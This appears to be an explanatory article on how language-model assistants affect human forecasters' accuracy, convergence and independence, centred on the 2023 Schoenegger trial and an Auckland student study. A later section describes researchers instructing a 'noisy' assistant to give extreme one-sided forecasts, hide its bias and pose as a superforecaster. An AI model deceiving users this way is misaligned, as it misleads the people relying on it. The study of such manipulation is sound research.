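# Human forecasters given language-model forecasts: accuracy, convergence and independence

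## What is being measured when a forecaster consults a language model?

Judgemental forecasting is the prediction of future events by people rather than by a statistical formula that extrapolates past data. A forecaster states a probability, such as a 30% chance that a government falls by June, or a quantity, such as the number of migrants who will reach Europe by sea in December. Once the outcome is known, the organisers compare it with the forecast. Public platforms such as Metaculus collect these forecasts, and IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, has funded large forecasting tournaments.

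Much of the field's interest is in crowds. The mean or median of many people's forecasts on one question, known as the aggregate, is usually closer to the truth than most of the individual forecasts, because people know different things and one person's overestimate offsets another's underestimate. But aggregation works best when the forecasts are diverse and independent, and it loses value when they share a common source, as Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI-Augmented Predictions*.

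A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to write replies to questions. It can discuss a forecasting problem and give a numerical forecast. Since 2023, researchers have run experiments in which people can consult a model while forecasting. In the experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues, 991 people each had a chat assistant open while they worked. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) treats AI assistance as a new form of social influence, because many individuals privately consult the same source.

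Showing forecasters a machine's prediction predates language-model assistants. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2019 tournament test of SAGE, a system that displayed statistical forecasts beside 177 of its 398 questions and brought modest gains in accuracy. A chat assistant also gives reasons, answers follow-up questions and comments on the forecaster's own draft, so it can influence a forecaster through argument as well as through a number.

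An unassisted forecast is a person's prediction before, or without, seeing any model output on the question. An assisted forecast is the person's prediction after consulting a language model about it. The model forecast is the prediction the model gives by itself. It takes separate measurements to determine whether assisted forecasts are better than unassisted ones, how far they have moved toward the model forecast, and whether they still contain any information the model forecast lacks.

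### Scoring a forecast

For probabilities the standard measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(f_n-o_n)^2$$

Here $f_n$ is the probability on question $n$, and $o_n$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to an event that happens and 30% to one that does not. The errors are 0.2 and 0.3, their squares are 0.04 and 0.09, and the score is the mean of the squares, 0.065. Lower scores are better. A forecaster with perfect foresight scores 0, and one who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

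Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. If an event fails to happen, a forecast of 60% scores 0.36 and a forecast of 90% scores 0.81, where lower is better. Squaring also gives forecasters the best expected score when they report what they believe. A forecaster who believes that an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by writing 70%, and 0.30 by writing 100%.

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau designed the score for that second property. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he wanted a scoring method that would give meteorologists no reason to report something other than what they believed. In his worked example, ten forecasts of rain score 0.19. Rain fell on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who had written 30% every time would have scored 0.42. Brier summed the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which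 doubles every figure; in the form above, the two scores are 0.095 and 0.21. Benjamin and colleagues also use a variant that runs from 0 to 2, so it is worth checking the scale before comparing scores from different papers.

Forecasts of quantities need a different measure, and the simplest is absolute error, the distance between forecast and truth in whatever units the question uses. A forecast of 12,000 arrivals when 10,000 people arrive has an absolute error of 2,000. It makes no sense to average an error in migrants with an error in stock-index points, so Schoenegger and colleagues, whose six questions included both, divided each error by the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the control group's scores on that question. This puts their accuracy figures in units of the control group's spread.

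### Weight of advice

To measure how far somebody moves toward a piece of advice, psychologists divide the distance moved by the distance available:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final forecast} - \text{first forecast}}{\text{advice} - \text{first forecast}}$$

According to *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025), the most common measure of advice taking is the weight a person gives the advice. This is the distance they move toward the advice divided by the distance between their initial forecast and the advice. If a person starts at 30%, the assistant gives 60%, and the person settles on 45%, they have moved 15 of a possible 30 points, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted it.

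*Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004) used an earlier version that takes the absolute values of the numerator and denominator. The two versions agree when the final answer lies between the first answer and the advice, as it did in over 95% of Yaniv's cases. They differ when someone reads the advice, finds the reasoning poor and moves away from it. Going from 30% to 20% after advice of 60% gives a weight of −0.33 in the signed form but +0.33 in the absolute form, as if the person had moved toward the advice. Both forms are unreliable when the first forecast is close to the advice. Somebody who starts at 58%, sees 60% and ends at 64% has a weight of 3, and if the first forecast equals the advice, the weight is undefined.

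In Yaniv's first experiment, thirty students estimated the years of fifteen historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. They then saw one other student's estimate for each event and answered again. They gave the other estimate a mean weight of only 0.27, yet their mean absolute error fell from 56.2 years to 44.8. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) pooled 129 datasets in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*. They found that people moved 32% of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality.

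An average weight can mislead, because if half the participants copy the advice and half ignore it, the mean is 0.5 although nobody compromised. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* also raises this problem. Yaniv's data show some of this split, since 58% of the individual weights rounded to 0.3 or less and 22% came to 0.7 or more.

Taking advice is also different from converging with other people. Yaniv's computer drew each piece of advice at random from a pool of fifty estimates, so the students were not all moving toward the same point, whereas forecasters who all consult one model move toward the same point or nearly the same one. If two forecasters at 20% and 60% see a model forecast of 50% and each move halfway to it, they end at 35% and 55%, and the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 20. If everybody gives a common number the weight $w$, every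 gap between two people shrinks to $1-w$ of its former size.

Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, observed this narrowing on the SAGE platform. People there gave the machine forecast a weight of only about 0.14 on average, and the variance of their forecasts was 0.052, against 0.073 among people who had not seen it. A weight of 0.14 implies a similar variance (0.86 squared times 0.073 is 0.054), but this is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the researchers estimated the weight from the same distributions of forecasts. The platform did not record what each person believed before seeing the machine forecast, so they had to use a control group in place of the missing first forecasts. Abeliuk and colleagues acknowledge that this method cannot distinguish strong confidence in one's own view from distrust of the machine.

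Chat assistants make the measurement harder still. The formula requires a first forecast and a single piece of numerical advice, and a conversation may include neither. Participants in Schoenegger and colleagues' experiment could ask their assistant for a complete forecast, for background facts, or for criticism of a forecast they had already drafted. Someone who asks only for last year's figures has received help, but no forecast that could be entered in the formula as advice. One could obtain the model's forecast separately and use that, but the person never saw it.

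### Accuracy, convergence and independence

Accuracy is how close a forecast is to the outcome. Convergence is the movement of a person's forecast toward the model's. A person's forecast is independent if it contains information about the outcome that the model's forecast does not. A practical test is whether the two forecasts together predict the outcome better than the model's forecast alone.

An invented example shows how the answers can differ. The model gives event A a 60% chance and event B a 90% chance, and both happen. Anna knows little about either event and starts at 50% on both, then copies the model's forecasts. Ben forecasts without assistance.

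| Forecast | Event A | Event B | Brier score | Score when averaged with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 60% | 90% | 0.085 | |
| Anna, unassisted | 50% | 50% | 0.250 | 0.146 |
| Anna, assisted | 60% | 90% | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| Ben, unassisted | 90% | 50% | 0.130 | 0.076 |

Anna's error falls by two thirds. An experiment on accuracy would count her as a success, and rightly, because she now has a much better forecast than she could have produced alone. But anyone who already has the model forecast learns nothing from hers. Ben is less accurate than the model and less accurate than assisted Anna, and he is the one worth asking: averaging his forecasts with the model's gives 0.076, better than either alone, because he was right about event A where the model was hesitant. (On two questions that could easily be luck. A real test needs many.)

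If neither event had happened, copying the model would have worsened Anna's Brier score from 0.250 to 0.585, but her weight of advice would still have been 1. Convergence is therefore not evidence of improved accuracy, and whether it helps depends on how accurate the model's forecasts are.

The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) makes the general point behind Ben's case, that a weaker forecaster with uncorrelated errors can add more than a stronger but redundant one. The SAGE data suggest that people and statistical models could complement each other in this way. Benjamin and colleagues compared their best statistical model with an aggregate of people who had never seen machine forecasts. The two performed similarly on average but did well on different questions, and their scores correlated at only 0.3 across questions. Those statistical models extrapolated numerical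 series, whereas a language model draws on much of what human forecasters read, so there is no reason to assume that its correlation with them would be as low.

Partial convergence is harder to interpret than copying. Suppose the model forecast is 60% and a person submits 45%. She may have believed 30% and moved halfway to the model's forecast, believed 40% and moved a quarter of the way, or believed 45% all along and ignored the model. If her first forecast was recorded, an observer can recover her own opinion. Without that record, the observer can't distinguish the three cases, although they imply quite different things about what she knew.

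Da and Huang (2020) studied Estimize, a website where professionals, amateurs and students predict company earnings. Users who looked at more public information, including other users' estimates, made better individual forecasts but a worse consensus, because they put less weight on what they privately knew. WashU's *Research on the wisdom of crowds* (2019) reports that the Estimize consensus beat Wall Street's nearly 57% of the time when users could see each other's estimates, and 64% of the time when they could not. No language model was involved, but the same pattern is a concern when forecasters consult one.

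AI systems can also score well on a forecasting benchmark by copying. ForecastBench is a public benchmark that scores AI systems and people on questions about the future. On its index, as Epoch AI describes it, perfect foresight scores 100 and an uninformed guess scores 50. Many of its questions come from prediction markets, and entrants see the market's price. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum post that recomputes the scores from public data, Dominus (2026) calculates that an entrant who submitted that price unchanged would score 70.93 on those questions. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, which is still lower than they would have scored by copying it.

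Independence affects more than the quality of any one crowd, because people also use human forecasts to check models. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) compares AI systems with the median forecast of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, and finds several systems statistically indistinguishable from them. The human forecasts date from 2024, and the institute plans a new round for autumn 2026. If participants in such a round consult the models being tested, a close match may mean only that they copied the models' forecasts.

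## Do people forecast better with a language-model assistant?

In the largest experiment on this question, people who could consult GPT-4-Turbo, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, made errors about a quarter smaller than those of people who had a weaker chatbot. Everyone in that experiment had a chatbot, so it does not show whether people forecast better with GPT-4-Turbo than with no assistant. A smaller experiment with students collected unassisted forecasts too. The students' forecasts improved modestly after they consulted GPT-4, but the researchers could not show that they improved more than those of another group that searched the web.

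### A trial with 991 forecasters

On 21 November 2023 Schoenegger and colleagues asked people to predict six quantities for the end of December. They had recruited 1,152 participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. The questions concerned:

- the closing value of a US index of transport shares
- the number of refugees and migrants arriving in Europe by sea during December
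- the computing power of the Bitcoin network
- the number of commercial flights in operation worldwide on 31 December
- the number of AI papers posted to a large preprint server during December
- the exchange rate between the US dollar and the Russian rouble

Participants could enter any number. The outcomes were more than five weeks away, so the answers were not yet available to the participants or the model.

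The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups, each with a different assistant on identical-looking web pages that imitated ChatGPT. The superforecasting assistant was GPT-4-Turbo, instructed to follow good forecasting practice: start with the base rate (how often similar things have happened), adjust for the case at hand, weigh the evidence on both sides, and give a range as well as a best estimate. The noisy assistant was the same model, instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The control group's assistant was DaVinci-003, an older and much smaller model, instructed to be helpful but give no forecasts. By design, the superforecasting group was 50% larger than each of the others.

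GPT-4-Turbo had no internet access and its training data ended in April 2023, so it could not look up November's exchange rate or the number of people who had crossed the Mediterranean in October. At best it could recall older figures. People had to have at least one exchange with their assistant, and could then use it as much as they wanted, up to an undisclosed limit of 25 messages. The researchers excluded 161 people who failed an attention check or never used the assistant, which left 991.

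Each participant received $5, and three people drawn at random from the ten best forecasters could earn another $100 each. The draw was meant to encourage honest answers. When only the best forecaster wins a prize, people can improve their chances by submitting an extreme number they don't believe, because a sensible answer rarely comes first among a thousand.

### From raw errors to scores

The answer box accepted anything, so some answers were wildly wrong. These outliers made the groups differ by as much as a factor of a thousand on some questions. Schoenegger and colleagues therefore processed the absolute errors in three steps before averaging them.

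1. They trimmed the errors on each question at 5%, pulling the largest 5% and the smallest 5% in to the edge of the remaining range. (They describe this as removing the values. But their question-level analysis contains 5,946 scores, exactly six for each of 991 people, so no scores can have disappeared.)
2. They divided each error by the standard deviation of the control group's errors on that question.
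3. They capped the result at 3.

Suppose the standard deviation on the migration question is 5,000 people. A participant whose forecast is off by 4,000 scores 0.8. One who is off by 40,000 would score 8, but scores are capped at 3. A participant's overall score is the mean of their six scores, and lower is better.

The researchers' preregistered plan, filed before they collected the data, applied the 5% trimming only to the control group. They trimmed all three groups instead and reported the departure in a footnote, explaining that outliers would otherwise have had too much influence on the means. The change is easy to defend, because trimming only the control group would have left extreme answers in the other two and tilted the comparison against GPT-4-Turbo. Still, the researchers made the change after the data had come in, and without trimming, a handful of participants could have decided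 the result.

### How large was the improvement?

The mean errors on each question, in units of the control group's spread, were as follows.

| Question | Control group | Superforecasting assistant | Noisy assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport share index | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Migrants arriving by sea | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin hash rate | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
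| AI papers | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Dollar–rouble rate | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| **All six** | **0.89** | **0.68** | **0.64** |
| **Without Bitcoin** | **0.67** | **0.40** | **0.47** |

The headline percentages are the reductions in the overall mean error relative to the control group:

$$\frac{0.89-0.68}{0.89}\approx 24\%\qquad\qquad\frac{0.89-0.64}{0.89}\approx 28\%$$

The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 0.14 to 0.28 for the superforecasting assistant and 0.17 to 0.32 for the noisy one, so the reductions are unlikely to be due to chance differences between the groups of participants. The researchers had predicted that the superforecasting assistant would help more. They detected no difference between the two, even though the noisy assistant's own forecasts were worse on all six questions.

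Those intervals account for chance in who took part, but not in which questions the researchers picked. Each assistant's group beat the control group on five of the six questions; the superforecasting group lost on Bitcoin and the noisy group lost on the rouble. If an assistant made no difference and each question were a coin toss, its group would still win at least five of the six about 11% of the time. Because so many people answered, the trial measured performance on these six questions precisely, but six questions are weak evidence about forecasting in general.

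Some of the gain seems to have come from preventing wild guesses. On the question about flights, the control group's mean error was 0.39, with a standard deviation of 1.00. A group in which one person in eight scored 3 and everyone else scored 0 would have almost the same mean (0.38) and standard deviation (0.99). So most of the control group was probably not far off, while a minority had no idea how many aircraft fly on a given day. An assistant that supplies the rough number is enough to correct their guesses. Median scores, which the researchers use to judge each group as a crowd, barely differed between the control group (0.55) and the superforecasting group (0.52), which fits this explanation.

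### The Bitcoin question

The Bitcoin question has an outsized influence on these results. The superforecasting group's six scores add up to 4.09, and Bitcoin accounts for 2.10 of that, just over half. In the control group, it accounts for 1.99 out of 5.33.

The question was about the Bitcoin network's hash rate, which is the number of guesses per second its computers make as they compete to add the next block of transactions. Measured in trillions of guesses per second, the answer at the end of 2023 was in the hundreds of millions. Few people know this, and many seem to have entered something closer to the price of a bitcoin, which was then in the tens of thousands of dollars. Schoenegger and colleagues found that participants with the noisy assistant were at most half as likely as the others to give a number that could have been a price. The noisy group's median answer was also five orders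 of magnitude higher.

When forecasts are scored by absolute error, a positive forecast that is too low can never miss by more than the true value. If the truth is 500 million, answers of 40,000 and 4,000 both miss by almost exactly 500 million, although one is ten times the other. An answer of 300 million misses by only 200 million. A group could therefore do well on this question by giving bigger numbers, whether or not its members understood what a hash rate is. The noisy assistant's instructions to make extreme forecasts may have pushed people's answers upward, but the researchers say they remain unsure of the mechanism.

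When the researchers repeated the analysis without the Bitcoin question, the mean error was 0.67 for the control group, 0.40 with the superforecasting assistant and 0.47 with the noisy assistant. The assistants therefore reduced error by about 40% and 30%. (The abstract gives 41% and 29%, presumably calculated from unrounded errors.) Users of the superforecasting assistant now had lower errors than users of the noisy one, by a margin that chance would not easily produce. Their combined error on these five questions was 0.38 points lower, but their error on Bitcoin was 0.63 points higher, which had reversed the order in the original analysis.

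Schoenegger and colleagues decided to leave the question out after seeing the data, and they label that analysis exploratory. One reason to drop it is that scores on a question many people misread mostly reflect who misread it. But forecasters also misread questions outside studies, and an assistant that explains what a hash rate is gives them real help. Both GPT-4-Turbo groups beat the control group with or without the question. Which assistant helped more depends entirely on whether the question is included, and they concede that their conclusion about this needs replication.

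### Why the published percentages vary

The improvements reported for this trial differ between versions of the paper. In the first preprint, Schoenegger and colleagues reported a 23% improvement for both assistants, and 43% and 28% when they excluded the Bitcoin question. In the version published in 2025 in *ACM Transactions on Interactive Intelligent Systems*, they reported 24% to 28% overall, and 41% and 29% without that question.

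Both versions use data from the same experiment with 991 people. In the preprint, the mean error was 0.82 for the control group, 0.63 with the superforecasting assistant (23% lower) and 0.60 with the noisy one (27% lower), so the preprint's single headline figure slightly understated the noisy assistant's benefit. The two versions differ mainly in the scale of the scores. In the preprint, the control group's scores on individual questions have standard deviations between 0.76 and 1.00. In the revised paper they are all 1.00, as they should be after division by the control group's own standard deviation. Dividing the preprint's scores by the preprint's standard deviations gives the revised scores to within rounding.

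The researchers' account of the trimming changed more between the preprint and the revised paper than their results did. In the preprint they described the 5% trimming as preregistered, and only in the revised paper did they mention that they had departed from the plan. They also first attributed the improvement to something other than the model's ability to predict, then softened this in the revised paper to say that the improvement was only partly independent of that ability.

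### Skill and difficulty

Studies of people working with language models have often found that the weakest performers gain the most. Schoenegger and colleagues cite such results for management consultants, customer-support agents, law students and programmers, and expected the same pattern among forecasters.

Before the main task, the researchers measured each participant's skill with a few quick questions. Participants estimated the probability of three events happening before the end of the year: US petrol rising above $4 a gallon, an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more anywhere in the world, and Mike Johnson losing the speakership of the House of Representatives. They also guessed the average answer that other participants would give. The researchers ranked everyone on a combination of the two tasks and compared the top half with the bottom half. The benefit of the superforecasting assistant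 differed between the halves by only 0.004, and the benefit of the noisy assistant by 0.001. Neither difference was close to statistically significant.

This null result is weaker evidence than it sounds. In the revised analysis, people in the top half had errors only 0.06 lower on the six main questions, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.23). If being in the top half hardly predicts who forecasts well, comparing the halves can't tell us much about whether good forecasters benefit less. The estimates are also imprecise. With a standard error of 0.06, the data are compatible with one half gaining 0.1 more than the other, which would be half of the superforecasting assistant's whole effect. The researchers acknowledge that such a short test can only separate people roughly, but they still count the result as evidence against the idea that AI mainly helps the less skilled. The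 test is too rough to support that conclusion.

The results on difficulty have a similar problem. A random tenth of the control group, which would be around thirty people, rated how hard each question seemed. They found migration and Bitcoin the hardest, so the researchers compared those two questions with the other four. The benefit of each assistant did not differ significantly between the hard and easier questions. But one of the two hard questions is the peculiar Bitcoin question, and excluding it leaves only migration. On that question, the superforecasting assistant may have helped somewhat more than elsewhere (p = 0.055), while the noisy assistant helped less (p = 0.004) and made almost no difference (0.68 against 0.71). A single question is too little evidence to establish whether language models are more useful when forecasting is hard.

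### The missing unaided group

The trial's most serious limit is that it has no unassisted forecasts to compare against. It compares people using a strong model that gives forecasts with people using a weak model instructed not to. The 24% to 28% gain in accuracy that people often cite as the benefit of using a language model is the difference between these two groups.

Schoenegger and colleagues had two reasons for this design. First, participants who have to open a website and talk to a chatbot spend time thinking about the questions, while participants without one might rush. Researchers comparing the two groups would then attribute to the assistant an improvement that came from effort. Second, DaVinci-003 was about as capable as the chatbots that anyone could use for free in 2023, so they thought it gave the control group no significant advantage over people working alone.

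The argument about effort is a good one, but the experiment did not test the claim about DaVinci-003. The weak model could have helped people by supplying a useful fact, in which case the real benefit of GPT-4-Turbo is larger than 24%. It could also have harmed them by inventing a figure or wasting their time, in which case the real benefit is smaller. If people working alone would have had a mean error of 0.75, the superforecasting assistant's 0.68 would be an improvement of 9%. If they would have had 0.65, the assistant would have made their forecasts slightly worse.

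The researchers concede in their limitations section that language-model assistants could make people forecast worse than they would with no model at all. Their data cannot rule this out, although they think it unlikely. It does seem unlikely for the question about flights, where the assistants appear to have removed a cluster of absurd answers. It is less clear for the share index and the exchange rate. Anyone can look up the latest value of either in a few seconds and use it as their forecast, but the trial includes no score for that simple rule. A model whose knowledge stopped in April might well have drawn people away from it.

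The control group's model was also both weaker than the other groups' models and instructed not to forecast. The researchers suggest that both differences mattered, and that people benefit from talking to a model that can reason about quantities and will give a number. The trial cannot separate the two effects, but a further group using GPT-4-Turbo with the same instruction not to forecast would have done so.

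### Students predicting a psychology experiment

In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024), every participant forecast twice, first without help and then with it, which avoided the problem of the missing baseline.

The participants predicted the unpublished results of a large experiment about anger at work. In that experiment, 7,665 people in 23 countries each judged a man or a woman who had responded to an incident at work with or without anger. They rated the person on six characteristics, including competence, warmth and being "out of control". For each characteristic, the effect of anger is the difference between the ratings of angry and non-angry people, in standard deviations. The researchers calculated it separately for each of the four combinations of male or female rater and male or female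 person judged, which gives 24 effects.

Between 26 September and 18 October 2023, 226 people, mostly students, came to a laboratory at the University of Auckland. They had 25 minutes to read the instructions and predict all 24 effects by themselves, and then another 25 minutes to revise their predictions. By random assignment, some could put any questions they liked to a GPT-4 chatbot while revising. The rest could search the web but could not use AI. After three exclusions there were 116 people in the chatbot group and 107 in the web group. (One of the paper's tables has these numbers the wrong way round. The degrees of freedom in the statistical tests agree with the text.)

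The main measure was each person's average squared error over the 24 effects. The researchers also calculated the correlation between each person's predictions and the real effects, which is high when the person gets the pattern right, even if they misjudge how large effects in psychology tend to be.

| | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median squared error, GPT-4 chatbot | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.0046 |
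| Median squared error, web search | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Mean correlation, GPT-4 chatbot | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.017 |
| Mean correlation, web search | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.14 |

Lippert and colleagues decided in advance to call a result statistically significant only if its p-value was below 0.005, and suggestive if it was between 0.005 and 0.05. By that standard, the chatbot group's squared error fell significantly, though only just, and the web group's did not fall significantly.

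The researchers found no significant difference between the GPT-4 group's improvement and the web-search group's, either in squared error (p = 0.11) or in correlation (p = 0.72). Only the GPT-4 group improved significantly, but that does not show that the two groups improved by different amounts. The GPT-4 group's final forecasts were better than the web group's (p = 0.006 for squared error), but so were its initial forecasts. The researchers had not preregistered the comparison of improvements, but it is the test that bears on whether a chatbot helps forecasters more than a search engine, and they consider the evidence on this inconclusive. Some of the gain in both groups may have come simply from considering the questions a second time.

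The improvement was also small. Squared error fell 15%, from 0.27 to 0.23, which corresponds to a fall of only about 8% in the typical miss, from about 0.52 standard deviations to 0.48. The 8% is more comparable to Schoenegger and colleagues' 24%, which is based on absolute errors. But the two trials' questions, participants and baselines still differ too much to conclude that assistance worked three times as well in one as in the other.

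Lippert and colleagues also asked GPT-4 the 24 questions directly, 50 times. The median squared error of its responses was 0.09, the same as that of 119 researchers who had made predictions for the anger study. The students who could consult GPT-4 ended with an error of 0.23, having closed only about a fifth of the gap between their first forecasts and the model's. Most of these students would have done much better by copying a typical set of GPT-4's predictions. However, students typing questions under time pressure may have received worse forecasts than Lippert and colleagues did. The team already knew the results when they wrote their prompt, although they committed themselves to a single prompt to limit their influence.

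All 24 effects come from a single study, so they are much less informative than 24 unrelated questions would be. The gender differences in that study were small, and most of the variation was between the six characteristics. A forecaster could therefore achieve a high correlation just by judging which characteristics anger affects most. The trial also did not include experts with a chatbot. The 119 researchers were far more accurate than the students from the start, and Lippert and colleagues leave open whether a model would have improved the researchers' predictions.

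### What has changed since 2023

Both trials ran in the autumn of 2023, and Schoenegger and colleagues warned that their result might not last. They compared forecasting with chess. People were much stronger than computers until 1994, they said, and for the next ten years a person working with a computer could still improve its play, but after 2004 computers were much stronger than people. If forecasting follows the same pattern, the benefit of combining a person with a model will also be temporary.

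The models have improved. The Forecasting Research Institute now finds some systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Several of these can use tools, extra context, additional training or combinations of models, none of which GPT-4-Turbo had in the 2023 trial. The institute's top entry comes from the company Cassi AI. The newest figures for predicting research results, the task that the Auckland students faced, come from Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* She collected 862 forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for 21 papers that had appeared since May 2026, too recently for the model to have learned their results in training. The median absolute error was 0.053 standard deviations. The mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.11 for GPT-4's individual attempts at the anger study. This comparison is rough, because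 the studies differ and small effects leave less room for large errors.

These studies measured models forecasting alone. They imply that an assistant today can offer better advice than GPT-4 could, but the Auckland students already had access to advice much better than their own forecasts and benefited little from it. A better model may therefore not improve the forecasts of the people who use it, and testing whether it does requires experiments with human forecasters.

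*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) studied people trading alongside algorithms, rather than forecasting with a chat assistant. In markets run in April 2023, 97 researchers and algorithmic agents trained on the outcomes of 402 earlier replications bet on whether published findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the studies. The agents gave no advice and influenced the human traders only by moving the market price. The team also ran markets without agents in three fields, and the results varied. The mixed markets had a lower mean absolute error in sociology (0.42 against 0.54), a higher one in psychology (0.52 against 0.38) and practically the same one in economics. Averaged over the three fields, the error was 0.45 with the agents and 0.44 without them, compared with 0.50 for a price of 50% on every finding.

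*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) is closer to the subject, but it mainly studies how much people rely on advice from an AI system or a human expert. Participants play city managers who make a forecast, receive advice that appears to come from one of these sources, and then forecast again.

A pilot by Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, included people with no AI. Its 77 participants worked in teams of three on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and some teams could consult one of four language models. The people without a model had a mean Brier score of 0.147. Ming reports results for the assisted participants in three groups, according to how they used the model, and these range from excellent to worse than guessing. The assisted participants' mean, weighted by group size, is about 0.136, only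 slightly better than the unassisted mean. The four models averaged 0.055 on their own.

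## What happens when the assistant is deliberately made a bad forecaster?

In Schoenegger and colleagues' trial, people with the noisy assistant beat the control group by about as much as people with the superforecasting assistant did, although the researchers had designed the noisy assistant to mislead them. The two groups' results differed on individual questions, however. Each group clearly did better than the other on three of the six, so their similar overall results don't show that the quality of the advice makes no difference.

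### Two sets of instructions

The two assistants differed only in their system prompt, the instructions that Schoenegger and colleagues placed before every conversation. They gave the superforecasting assistant the "ten commandments" from Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting*, which include breaking a hard problem into smaller ones and avoiding both overreacting and underreacting to evidence.

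The researchers told the model behind the noisy assistant that it was a biased forecaster with a terrible record who never considered base rates, comparable cases or other people's predictions. It had to start from an extreme personal position, mention only the evidence that supported that position, and admit no uncertainty. Its forecasts had to be "very different from any historical trend or expected value". It also had to hide all this, present its forecasts as reasonable, and try to convince people that it was a superforecaster. Every forecast had to include a number and an argument.

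These instructions combine extreme numbers, one-sided reasoning, false certainty and a false claim to expertise. The trial could not directly measure the harm from false certainty, because participants submitted a single number without a range. Someone who was sure of a wrong number scored the same as someone who entered it as a guess. The assistant's false certainty could affect the scores only by changing how closely people followed its advice, so the trial is a better test of extreme advice than of overconfidence.

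### The assistants' forecasts and their users' errors

To check that the instructions worked, the researchers also gave each assistant the text of the six questions and asked for a forecast, with no participant involved. The table shows how far each forecast was above or below the truth. The last two columns compare the mean error of each assistant's users with the control group's, and a negative figure means the users' error was lower.

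| Question | Superforecasting assistant's forecast | Noisy assistant's forecast | Users' error, superforecasting | Users' error, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport share index | −6% | +13% | −26% | −54% |
| Migrants arriving by sea | +20% | +471% | −52% | −4% |
| Bitcoin hash rate | −49% | +57% | +6% | −26% |
| Commercial flights | −4% | +46% | −62% | −92% |
| AI papers | −55% | +322% | −56% | −31% |
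| Dollar–rouble rate | −15% | +70% | −19% | +16% |

On all six questions, the noisy assistant's forecast was too high and further from the truth than the superforecasting assistant's. It wasn't instructed to give high numbers, but none of these quantities can fall below zero, which leaves more room for extreme forecasts above the truth than below it.

Users of the noisy assistant nevertheless had lower errors than users of the superforecasting assistant on the share index, the hash rate and flights, but higher errors on migrants, AI papers and the rouble. If the groups kept roughly their planned proportions after exclusions, each of these six differences is more than four times its standard error, so chance differences between participants are unlikely to explain any of them. On the rouble, the noisy group also did worse than the control group, but that difference is only about one and a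 half standard errors and could easily be due to chance. The trial does not clearly show that the noisy assistant reduced accuracy on any question compared with the control group's chatbot.

The three questions on which the noisy group beat the superforecasting group are also the three on which the noisy assistant's own forecast was least wrong. It was 13%, 46% and 57% too high on those, and 70%, 322% and 471% too high on the others. Three wins would land on exactly those questions one time in twenty by chance, so this is only a hint that the numbers mattered. (Percentages are also a crude way to compare different kinds of question. Missing by 13% is a serious error for a share index and a small one for a monthly count of migrants.)

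Participants may have seen numbers quite different from the published ones. The researchers published only one figure per assistant and question, but they ran both assistants at a temperature of 0.8, a setting that makes a model's replies vary from one request to the next, and participants phrased their own requests. Someone who asked the noisy assistant about migration may have received a number that was much less than 471% too high, or no number at all.

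### Why did the bad advice not do more harm?

Schoenegger and colleagues think much of the benefit may come from discussing the questions with a capable model, which would explain why both groups beat the control group. But discussion can't be the only explanation. If the model's numbers and arguments made no difference, the two groups should have had similar errors on each question, but on the question about migrants the noisy group's error was twice the superforecasting group's.

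Even a poor forecast may prevent wild guesses. The noisy assistant's worst forecast was 5.7 times the true value, still within a factor of ten. Schoenegger and colleagues' appendix shows that most of the noisy group's advantage came from fewer errors at the upper limit set by the trimming.

The flights question shows how little a moderate error can matter on this scale. The noisy assistant's own forecast was 46% too high, yet its users had a mean error of 0.03. If they had all submitted that forecast, an error of 0.03 would mean that one unit of the score was about fifteen times the true number of flights. A few enormous answers in the control group could make the unit that large, and a forecast that was off by 50% would then score almost as well as a perfect one.

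But if this explanation is right, users of the superforecasting assistant should have avoided absurd answers at least as often, because its forecasts were also roughly the right size and were closer to the truth. One possible reason they did not is that the noisy assistant had to give a number with every forecast and defend it without reservations. Its users may have got a definite number more often, while some users of the superforecasting assistant may have received a long discussion and then made up their own number. Schoenegger and colleagues did not analyse the conversations, which could show whether this happened.

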